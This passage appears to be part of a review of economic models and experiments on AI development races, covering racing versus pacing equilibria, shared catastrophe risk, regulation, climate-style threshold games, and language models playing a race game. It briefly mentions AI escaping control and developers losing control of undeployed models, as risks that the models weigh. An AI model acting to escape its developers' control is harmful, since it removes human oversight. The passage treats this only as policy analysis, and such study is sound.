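Real developers may imitate successful rivals instead of calculating the best response to them. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who tend to copy those who earn more. Pairs of developers race over many rounds, and each is either SAFE or UNSAFE. UNSAFE developers work faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their winnings.

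Suppose that the final prize is much larger than any earnings along the way and that unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. Two SAFE developers share the prize, and each one's earnings count as 1 per round. Two UNSAFE developers also share it but finish sooner, so each earns 1.5 per round if it avoids a setback. If a SAFE developer meets an UNSAFE one, the UNSAFE developer takes the whole prize and earns 3 per round if it avoids a setback, while the SAFE developer earns almost nothing.

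Developers as a group earn more from safe work if the chance of a setback is above 33%. At 33%, the expected payoff when everyone works unsafely (1.5 × 67%) equals the payoff of 1 when everyone works safely. But safe work usually spreads only if it also earns more against an even mix of SAFE and UNSAFE developers. Against one opponent of each type, a SAFE developer earns a total of 1 (1 + 0), while an UNSAFE developer earns 4.5 (3 + 1.5) multiplied by its chance of avoiding a setback. Safe work therefore earns more against the mix only if the chance of a setback is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers who copy one another end up working unsafely, even though all of them would earn more if everyone worked safely.

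This range widens with more than two developers, since a single UNSAFE developer can beat the rest. If the prize is a long way off, current earnings matter more and safe work usually prevails. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), unsafe work becomes much less common when a few developers have far more connections than the others. Regulators might then achieve a lot by influencing those few.

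Han and colleagues advise against restraining unsafe work when the chance of a setback is below 33%, because developers then earn more by taking the risk. That advice makes sense if the setback is a failed product but not if it is a global catastrophe, because the calculation counts only the developers' gains and losses.

### Whether more developers mean more danger

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe. Once the market passes a critical size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

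An AI firm that drops out of the race would still suffer from a disaster caused by someone else, so it may as well stay in and try to win (Dziuda, University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). This would also explain why some company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation but keep building it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that making the catastrophe worse does not deter developers from deploying early. Every rival would suffer the same loss, so it cancels out when each one decides how early to deploy. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, fear of disaster does restrain the winner, because its own carelessness causes the disaster. Which result applies depends on how much a developer believes its own choices affect the total risk. A developer that expects somebody else to cause a catastrophe anyway has little reason to be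 careful.

It is less certain that more firms mean more danger. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that the most reckless developer sets the risk for everyone. With N developers, the reward for being slightly more reckless is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0 for a single developer, 0.25 for two, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. The reward falls beyond two because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are many rivals. Two developers are therefore the worst case, provided that developers fear catastrophe more than they value winning.

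Merging five developers into two would thus reduce the danger in the Chicago model and increase it in Polborn's. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that the effect of adding laboratories depends on where the hazard comes from. If extra laboratories do not add to the industry's total hazard at a given research effort, each laboratory puts more effort into research as their number grows. If each new laboratory brings its own hazard, laboratories may put in less effort, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. The theoretical case for merging developers is therefore weaker than the case for the general claim that rivalry is more dangerous than a single developer.

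### Assumptions that change the answer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that takes no precautions is sure to cause a disaster. Suppose the chance were only 50%. With a lead of D = 0.3, the leader can still choose a safety level of 0.3, because even a runner-up with no precautions cannot catch up. Any higher level would lead the runner-up to overtake, whether enmity is 1 or 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 35% in both cases. Enmity would have to fall below about 0.23 before the leader could be any safer. Building trust between rivals may therefore achieve less when they consider the danger moderate than when they consider it overwhelming.

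The pressure to cut corners on safety comes partly from the assumption that only one developer can win a valuable prize. If several developers can profit from AI, each has less to lose by falling behind, and the pressure falls. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy too early, but also that firms may hold back to learn from rivals' experiments.

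In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in practice a developer that is behind may still run dangerous tests or release a dangerous system. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, when both states' precautions count equally, each state is slowed by all of its own precautions but provides only half of the protection. This can reduce safety by up to 45% when enmity is 0.9 and capabilities are unknown.

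A larger lead may not reduce the danger if the developer behind can deploy anyway. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models rival states and finds that the one behind waits to catch up before using a risky technology, provided that the rivalry is only moderately hostile or that state is not very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap in that model reduces risk when hostility is low but increases it when hostility is high. Helping a careful developer extend its lead could therefore increase the risk in a very hostile rivalry.

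Models of a single contest give each developer one decision, but real developers can change course after seeing what their rivals do. Models in which firms adjust their speed over time, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, can produce restraint as well as racing.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team considers only the loss it would bear itself, and the model leaves out harm to the public. Gan separates the effect of competing for the prize from the hazard that each laboratory imposes on the others. In the main calculation, racing leads to a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a common limit on research reduces it to about 4%. Competition for the prize accounts for roughly two-thirds of the difference. But Gan takes the 75% from a scenario and sets the strength of rivalry so that laboratories spend half of their computing power on research, so the calculation shows the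 effect of racing in that scenario and doesn't measure how hard real laboratories race.

The model by Han and colleagues has no regulator, but others can discover unsafe work, and the developer then loses its earnings for that round. When the final prize is close, this penalty hardly deters unsafe work, even if the chance of discovery is high, because the prize is worth much more than one round's earnings. It deters much better when the prize is distant. In a short race, a regulator would therefore have to threaten the prize itself, for example by blocking the release of an unsafe system.

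### The race to the top

Competition could also improve safety through a race to the top. If customers, skilled employees or regulators favour careful developers, a company can get ahead by being safer, and its rivals then have to improve to keep up.

A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how strong that reward must be. If precautions restore a fraction r of the speed they take away, perhaps because safer products earn more money for research, the leader's maximum safety rises from D/e to D/(e(1 − r)). With D = 0.3 and e = 1, restoring half of the lost speed cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%, and complete safety requires r to be at least 0.7.

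But if the teams are equally capable, D is 0, and a reward that covers only part of the cost of precautions has no effect, because each team can still win by being slightly less careful than the other. If the reward covers the full cost, so that r is 1 or more, teams have no reason to give up precautions. Luck would make this cutoff less sharp, since a slightly faster team would no longer be sure to win.

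Rewards of that size are plausible for some kinds of safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that strong competition should lead AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality. For example, an assistant that follows instructions reliably is both safer and more useful. But the paper also finds that companies neglect catastrophic risks, and cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

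Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a global catastrophe than for reliability. They would suffer from a catastrophe whichever company they bought from, and one customer's choice barely changes the odds. A company might therefore win customers by making its AI more reliable while cutting the precautions that matter most for preventing catastrophe.

A developer could instead try to change its rivals' behaviour by committing to caution. In the Chicago model, rivals should respond to a believable commitment by slowing down too, which can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, however, rivals slow only part of the way when one laboratory adopts the common limit alone, and under other assumptions about the prize they may not slow at all.

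In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer's restraint can benefit the world but leave the developer worse off. If the leader with D = 0.3 and e = 1 commits to complete safety, the runner-up can win with a safety level of just under 0.7, so the chance of disaster falls from 70% to about 30%. But the leader loses the race, so its own expected payoff falls from 0.3 to 0. A careful developer can therefore make the contest safer even if a less careful one overtakes it, but it needs a reason other than winning to do so.

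The race to the top can outweigh the race to the bottom only if the reward for caution makes up for nearly all the speed lost, at least among closely matched rivals. The reward also has to apply to precautions against catastrophe as well as everyday reliability, arrive before the contest is over, and reach every developer that could cause a catastrophe. Large customers, insurers and governments could create such rewards by dealing only with developers whose safeguards they have checked, although a secret military project would have no such customers to lose.

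## Models of a long race: when rivals would slow down unforced

In a race that lasts for years, a developer can slow down, watch whether its rival slows too, and speed up again if the rival doesn't. This makes restraint possible without a regulator, but only under certain conditions, and economists disagree about whether AI development meets them.

### Two firms that can change speed at any time

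*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, describes two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A year at full speed adds one unit of capability. Safety, which covers safety research and the readiness of institutions, advances by itself at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the safety level. Once it passes that level, both firms face a hazard, which is a yearly chance of a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

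Each firm's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and shrinks at rate b with its rival's, and a is larger than b. Firms also discount future profits at a rate r. Suppose that both firms start exactly at the safety level and that the hazard above it is a constant h. They could do one of two things together:

- **Pace:** Both advance at speed g, so they never face any danger. Profits grow at g(a − b) a year, and the firm's future is worth 1/(r − g(a − b)) years of current profit.
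- **Race:** Both advance at full speed. Profits grow faster, at a − b a year, but the hazard works like extra discounting. The future is worth 1/(r + h − (a − b)) years of current profit.

Pacing is worth more to both firms than racing if the hazard h is greater than (1 − g)(a − b). With g = 0.5, a = 0.20 and b = 0.10, the threshold is 5% a year. If r is 15%, pacing is worth 10 years of current profit, while racing is worth 14.3 years at a hazard of 2%, 10 at 5% and 7.7 at 8%.

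This comparison shows which outcome the firms would choose together, but not what each would do on its own. Below 5%, pacing cannot last, because either firm can race and get at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does. Above 5%, pacing can be an equilibrium, but so can racing, since a firm that slows alone falls behind a rival that keeps racing.

Racing stops being an equilibrium only when a firm gains by slowing even if its rival never slows. Suppose the leading firm spends a short time t advancing at the safety level while its rival races. It avoids a hazard of h × t but gives up (1 − g)t of capability, which lowers its later profits by a fraction a(1 − g)t. The rival races either way, so b does not affect the comparison. The firm therefore gains by slowing alone if h exceeds (1 − g)a, which is 10% a year in the example.

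| Hazard in the example | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| 5% to 10% a year | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 10% a year | Pacing, but not constant racing |

The middle range resembles an assurance game. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this range, a leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, gets a payoff about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. The loss is small, but it makes slowing alone the worse choice if the rival won't respond.

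When pacing works, the leader lets its rival catch up. The rival races until it draws even, and then both keep to the safety level. So a developer that races while it is behind has not necessarily rejected restraint.

Firms also have to start pacing early enough. If they are already above the safety level, they have to pause until safety catches up, and the danger continues while they wait. At a hazard of 8% in the example, two evenly matched firms would wait if they were less than about 1.1 units above safety, a pause of up to 2.3 years. If they were further above it, both would rather race and accept the risk.

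Faster safety progress reduces what firms give up by pacing. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the two thresholds would fall to 2% and 4%. But if the hazard grows steadily with the gap between capability and safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability, because that gap then widens only slowly.

### Hidden progress and slow responses

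Developers usually have internal AI models that their rivals haven't seen. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can therefore race in secret. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm has a lead that the rival cannot close. The longer a new AI model stays private, the larger that lead and the stronger the temptation to race in secret.

With the same example numbers, their formulas give the longest delay at which pacing can survive:

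| Hazard | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | None |
| 5.5% a year | 1.0 years |
| 6% a year | 2.1 years |
| 8% a year | 8.2 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any delay |

These delays look long because profits in the example change slowly. If every yearly rate were ten times as high, the delays would be a tenth as long, and the 2.1-year delay would become about two and a half months.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain from revealing internal progress, for instance through independent evaluators who work inside the company. Their analysis may understate the need for such disclosure, because it assumes that an AI model is neither profitable nor dangerous until the firm deploys it. But a developer can use an undeployed model to speed up its own research, and could lose control of it before any rival knew it existed.

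Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that if computing power keeps growing during a pause, a secret project needs less and less time to reach the frontier where others stopped. Rivals then have less time to respond, so an agreement that is safe in its first year may not be safe in its third.

Delays in learning that a rival has stopped are even more damaging if stopping is permanent. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a firm that stops can never restart and that the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, but rivalry pushes them further first. In one example, firms stop when the hazard reaches 0.3 if they split the market evenly regardless of their capabilities, but may continue until it reaches 0.8 if the more capable firm wins a larger share. If firms learn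 of a rival's stop slowly enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

That model also allows for a rival that would never stop. If each firm thinks its rival is fairly likely to be like this, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, learning sooner what a rival has done doesn't always help. Each firm would like to stop second, and with quick detection it loses less by waiting for the other to go first. As transparency increases, early restraint can therefore become harder to sustain before it becomes easier.

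### How much faster rivals go than they would under a common rule

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* covers a shorter and more dangerous period, from when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose a fixed share of their computing power to use for research that makes models more capable. Each devotes 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also prolongs the period when dangerous models are already in use.

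Two forces make a laboratory go faster than it would under a common rule. The first is the contest for commercial leadership, in which a year's head start over two level rivals raises a laboratory's chance of winning from 33% to 55%. The second is what Gan calls the hazard externality, meaning that each laboratory produces a third of the industry's hazard and ignores the effect of its speed on the other two.

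The size of these forces follows from a comparison of costs and benefits:

1. Finishing a month earlier is worth about 2.75% of a laboratory's expected payoff. Earlier payment accounts for 0.25% and better odds of winning for 2.5%.
2. If one laboratory delays by a month, the total hazard falls by only a third as much as if all three delay.
3. A laboratory therefore slows down only if a month's delay by all three would raise the chance of survival by about 8% of its current value (3 × 2.75%).
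4. Under a common rule, all three finish together and nobody's odds of winning change. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by just 0.25% of its current value.

Gan's main results are as follows:

| Case | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
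| No reward for finishing first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The chance of catastrophe under a common rule falls further, to about 4%, if every laboratory must also spend 25% of its computing power on safety. Limiting research to 0.06% of computing power is close to a pause, but research still finishes within six years because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A rule that governments would accept might be more like the one-year delay, which leaves the chance of catastrophe at almost 50%.

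If only one laboratory adopts the 0.06% limit, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves.

In Gan's model, sharing all research slows laboratories to the same pace as a common rule would. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each laboratory's research would also advance everyone's AI, so the laboratory would take account of all the extra danger its research caused. Real open-source releases, however, come late, leave some research private and also help foreign rivals. The model also covers only the hazard of AI escaping control, not the danger that someone uses published research to build a weapon.

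Gan applies the model to the voluntary accord on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each laboratory still gains as much from going faster. The audits could still make development safer. If they led every laboratory to raise its safety spending from 5% to 25% of computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The chance would not fall further because the laboratories would respond to the lower danger by raising their research share to 75%. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

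The 50% research share in the racing case is an assumption. The 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the three companies are also assumptions, taken from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives them only "for the sake of example".

Gan also tests a less dangerous scenario, in which racing leads to a 25% chance of catastrophe. The common rule still cuts this sharply, to 3.8%, but the gap is 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main scenario. On average, the contest explains less than half of this smaller gap, compared with about two-thirds of the gap in the main scenario. The case for a common rule is therefore more robust than the claim that commercial rivalry is the main cause of the danger.

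### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two players each decide when to deploy an AI that could be worth V to the winner but could also cause a disaster in which each player loses D. The race ends as soon as one of them deploys.

Suppose that deployment costs 10, the AI has a 50% chance of being safe, and the winner takes everything. A player's two options are then worth:

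- **Deploy first:** 0.5V − 0.5D − 10
- **Let the rival deploy first:** −0.5D

The expected loss from disaster, 0.5D, appears in both lines and cancels out. Deploying first is better whenever V is more than 20, however large the disaster would be. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V is more than 20 + D. If D is 100, then for any V between 20 and 120 both players want to deploy first even though they expect a loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the upper limit rises to 1,020, so a worse disaster widens the range in which players act against their own interests.

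Fear can even speed up the race. Suppose a player thinks its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 45%. The expected loss from letting the rival go first is now 0.55D, so deploying first is better whenever V is more than 20 − 0.1D. With D at 100, the player deploys once V passes 10 instead of 20. With D at 200, it deploys even if the AI is worth almost nothing. Developers therefore have the strongest reason to hurry when they are very worried about AI and confident that they are more careful than their rivals.

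Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led to rules that changed the payoffs. One such rule would give the loser a share of the prize. With D at 100 in the example, that share would have to be about 45% for the players to wait as long as is best for both together. Another rule would require developers to put up a large deposit, which they would forfeit if they deployed an AI without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to each player. Tan concedes that this is impossible for a global catastrophe, though a smaller deposit would still help.

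### What the rival would do otherwise

Tan's result depends on what each player expects to happen if it waits. Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy, and leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. Tan justifies this by assuming that the race is already under way and the rival will not stop.

The size of the disaster does not affect the decision only if each player is certain that the other will deploy. Suppose instead that a player thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival will hold back, and that neither gains or loses anything if both do. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.45D instead of 0.5D, so deploying first is better only if V is more than 20 + 0.1D. That threshold is 30 if D is 100 and 120 if D is 1,000. If the disaster is large enough, even a slim chance of mutual restraint is a reason to wait.

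Fudenberg and Koh assume instead that a firm can see its rival slow down and do the same, so both can reach safety by waiting. Tan notes that nuclear deterrence works the same way. A state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to hold back.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence, with racing assumed to carry a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states fear losing control much more than losing the race, each pauses whatever the other does. If they fear losing the race much more, both race, especially when they are almost level. When the two fears are closer in strength, both states may pause if they trust each other, or the leader may pause while the state behind keeps racing. A joint pause is easier to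 sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage, or when there is moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built. Roussel and colleagues concede that the scope for a joint pause currently looks limited.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a developer that treats its rival's speed as fixed will underestimate the benefit of slowing down. The most useful evidence would be a case in which one developer visibly slowed for safety reasons and its rivals had a chance to follow. It would support Tan if the rivals sped up or carried on as before, and Fudenberg and Koh if they slowed as well without any new law.

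A serious accident would provide another test. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, firms can only race when they believe the hazard is 4% a year, but pacing becomes possible if an accident raises their estimate to 8%. Tan would expect no slowdown, and perhaps a faster race, unless governments changed the rules.

### Whether second place is worth anything

Tan assumes the loser gets almost nothing. If the players shared the prize equally, neither would gain by going first and the suicide region would disappear. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls behind keeps earning profits and can catch up if the leader pauses. Gan's model is between these two, since a year's lead helps a laboratory a lot but leaves its rivals a combined 45% chance of winning.

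Evidence about how quickly followers catch up and how easily customers switch between companies can help show how long a lead in commercial AI lasts. But past markets may be a poor guide to superintelligence, because an AI that could rapidly improve itself, or give one state a decisive military advantage, might turn a short lead into a permanent one.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the risk of losing control of superintelligence weakens the case for racing to build it. Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, but people would also be most likely to lose control of it then. That risk and the danger of a pre-emptive attack by the losing side would make a lead less likely to bring the advantage that made the race seem necessary.

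### Whether promises to slow down can hold

Gan reaches a different conclusion about voluntary restraint from Fudenberg and Koh because their models give developers different ways to respond to rivals. In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses one research share for the whole period. It cannot punish a rival for breaking a promise, so every laboratory would gain by breaking its own. Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed at any time, so each firm can go slowly for as long as the other does and threaten to race forever if the other speeds up. This threat is credible unless the hazard is so high that a firm would want to slow down even if its rival did not.

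Gan acknowledges that laboratories that could adjust their speed might behave differently. The prediction about the White House accord is still plausible, because the companies made no enforceable promise about speed. But the accord's audits might indirectly make secret racing harder if they showed rivals how far each company's internal models had advanced. Gan's model cannot capture this effect. The accord does not require companies to publish the audit results, so rivals may never learn them.

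### Whether extra time makes AI safer

Slowing down is worthwhile only if people use the time to reduce the danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at the same rate however fast the firms go. If safety research depends on more capable models, as defenders of speed argue, slowing down would be worth less than Fudenberg and Koh's model implies. Gan assumes that every month adds to safety knowledge. Without that assumption, delay would only prolong the danger, so the racing laboratories would not choose it and a common rule would not require it.

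The two models also differ on how developers respond to better safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, there is a completely safe level of capability, and better research makes that level rise faster. Developers then give up less by staying within it, which encourages restraint. In Gan's model, laboratories never reach a completely safe level. Better research makes each step less dangerous, so they take steps faster. Whether safety research slows or speeds up a race may therefore depend on whether developers can identify a level of capability that they and their rivals agree is safe.

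### How the danger compares with the rewards

Fear of disaster restrains firms only if the risk is large compared with their gains from progress. Gan's 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months corresponds to an average hazard rate of about 92% a year (such a rate can exceed 100%). In the earlier example, where a year of progress raised a firm's profits by about 20%, that hazard would be far more than enough to stop constant racing.

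But profits could grow much faster as AI approached superintelligence. Suppose a year of full-speed progress multiplied a firm's profits by about seven (a = 2), and the same progress by its rival cut them by almost two-thirds (b = 1). With g still at 0.5, pacing would become possible only at a hazard of 50% a year, and constant racing would remain an equilibrium up to 100% a year. Both racing and pacing would then be possible even with a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months. With a 25% chance over the same period (a hazard of about 19% a year), only racing would be possible.

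Whether developers would slow down depends on the hazard they themselves believe in. A developer who expects a 10% chance of disaster over ten years is assuming a hazard of about 1% a year. That would alarm most of the public, but it is too low to make pacing an equilibrium under either set of numbers. Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits a disaster would destroy, but they note that pacing becomes easier if firms also care about harm to everyone else.

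## Experiments and simulation games on shared danger

Researchers had climate change in mind when they designed many of the experiments relevant to these models. The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced one widely used design in 2008.

In one game, each student in a group of six received €40. In each of ten rounds, every student put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing all of it. Ten groups faced a 90% risk of loss, ten faced 50% and ten faced 10%. Five groups reached the target at 90% risk, one at 50% and none at 10%.

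A student who paid a fair share of the target kept €20, while a student in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep €4 at the 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. The target was therefore clearly worth paying for only at the highest risk, and even then half of the groups missed it, mostly by a little, although every group knew exactly how much it needed.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

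Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, studied groups that did not know how much they had to contribute to avoid a loss. They put 500 German students into 50 groups of ten. Each student had €31 and could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell below a threshold, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

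Ten groups knew the threshold was 150 chips. The others knew only a range around 150, and a computer picked the exact threshold after they had contributed.

| Danger line | Expected loss from withholding one chip | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
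| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145 to 155 chip condition, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of escaping catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when the range widened from 10 chips to 20.

The expected losses explain why. Suppose a group is about to contribute just enough to be completely safe, and one student considers withholding a €1 chip. That saves €0.95, because the student would have received €0.05 for contributing it. If the group knows where the line is, the missing chip causes the disaster and costs the student €15. If the line could be anywhere within a range of 10 chips, the missing chip adds 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster, an expected loss of €1.50, which is still more than the saving. With a range of 20 chips, the expected loss is only €0.75, so withholding the chip pays. Withholding starts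 to pay when the range exceeds about 15.8 chips, which is €15 divided by €0.95.

The students are in an assurance game below that width and a prisoner's dilemma above it. The chip still benefits the group as a whole. With a range of 20, it costs one student €1 and reduces the ten students' combined expected losses by €7.50.

AI developers know much less about their danger line than these students did. Nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control of AI, or whether there is a single such level. A developer can therefore always think that its next step is unlikely to be fatal. Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms pace themselves at a safety level that both can see, leaves out this uncertainty.

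Barrett and Dannenberg's formula also implies that cooperation is possible despite an uncertain line if the potential loss is large enough. If each student stood to lose €150 instead of €15, cooperation could be an equilibrium for any range up to about 158 chips, which includes the widest range they tested. An AI catastrophe that killed the developers too would be a very large loss, but it could only encourage them to cooperate if they believed the danger was real. Even then, contributing nothing would also be an equilibrium.

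Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be seems to harm cooperation less. Barrett and Dannenberg cite theory and their own earlier experiment, which suggest that it should not affect behaviour. Developers may therefore find it easier to cooperate when they disagree about whether a catastrophe would kill millions or everyone than when they disagree about which model would be the first dangerous one.

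### Warnings and promises

Tests for dangerous capabilities could narrow the uncertainty about AI, much as signs of an approaching tipping point could for the climate. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) examined whether a late warning helps. It used a version of Milinski's game with 240 participants in 40 groups of six. Most groups began knowing only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of them learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132.

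The narrower warning increased cooperation and reduced the chance of disaster, though not reliably. The wider one did not have this effect. A calculation like the one for the chips suggests why even the narrower warning helped only weakly. Each player has to contribute $22 to make the group completely safe, which leaves $18. A player who withholds $2 keeps $20 but adds about 8 percentage points to the chance of losing 90% of it. That leaves about $18.50 on average, so cheating is still slightly more profitable.

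Talking helps when people have a clear target. In an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, which Hurlstone and colleagues review, software made three players in each group of six contribute the maximum for the first three rounds and the other three contribute nothing, which left the second three richer. When the players took over, the richer ones kept giving much less. Many more groups avoided the disaster when players could announce pledges, because the rich offered to make up the difference and the poor believed them. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also found better results when players could tell one another how they felt about the game and its prospects. The messages kept willing players contributing after the group had fallen behind but had no effect on committed free riders.

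This is encouraging for a small group of developers who mostly want to be careful, but less so if one determined free rider can cause the disaster alone. The experiment also leaves out much of what shapes a company's choices. Barrett and Dannenberg's students were anonymous, played once for money and could lose €15. Company leaders know their rivals by name, deal with them for years and answer to investors. Concern for their reputation might make them more cooperative than the students, while pressure from investors might make them less so.

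A bigger difference between these games and an AI race is that the games have a shared danger but no prize for being first. A student who withholds a chip saves €1 but does not overtake anyone.

### People in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds the prize but removes the shared danger. The experiment paired 340 people online, each playing a company. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them.

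Choosing Unsafe increased a player's risk of a setback that would wipe out their own earnings. Only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback. A player who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the pair, and a player who chose it half the time faced half that risk.

The researchers preregistered two predictions, and both failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. They chose Unsafe more often when the maximum was 10%. An evolutionary model of the same game, at its main setting, predicts 99% unsafe play for the lowest maximum, 98% for the middle one and 2% for the highest. Real players' behavior did not change that abruptly, which is a reason to distrust the sharp thresholds in formal models.

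In analyses that the researchers had not planned, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's last move. In a model that also included the player's own last move and position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players whose first move was Unsafe also tended to choose it later.

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was statistically significant at the 5% level in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

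Every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show how much rivalry increased unsafe play. Measuring that would require a comparison group with no prize for finishing first. The game would also match the claim about AI more closely if one player's setback ruined both, because each player would then be at risk from the other's carelessness as well as their own.

### Language models as the developers

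Language models can play the same game far more cheaply than people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 records of play from each of seven models with those of the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, 73% for Gemini-3-Flash and 83%, the highest of the seven, for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

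A researcher could therefore make an AI race look safe or reckless by choosing which model plays it. Most models also played similarly from one race to the next, while the human players' strategies varied widely. A single reckless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and a simulation whose players vary little could miss that risk.

In races with three to five players, adding competitors did not consistently raise or lower unsafe play. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of its decisions when it was leading or tied for the lead and in 33% when it was last. But when the prompt described the company's executive as strongly risk-seeking, it chose Unsafe in 63% of decisions in the lead and 50% in last place.

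It is also unclear how well models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly predicted how a round would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Its choices also depended on the story used to present the game. When the story was about technology, it never chose Unsafe at any level of risk, but under other stories with identical rules it did so up to about a third of the time. Larger models may understand the game much better, but their training data includes a great deal about AI races and the importance of safety, so they may choose "Safe" more because of that training than because of the game's payoffs.

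### Officials and experts in simulated crises

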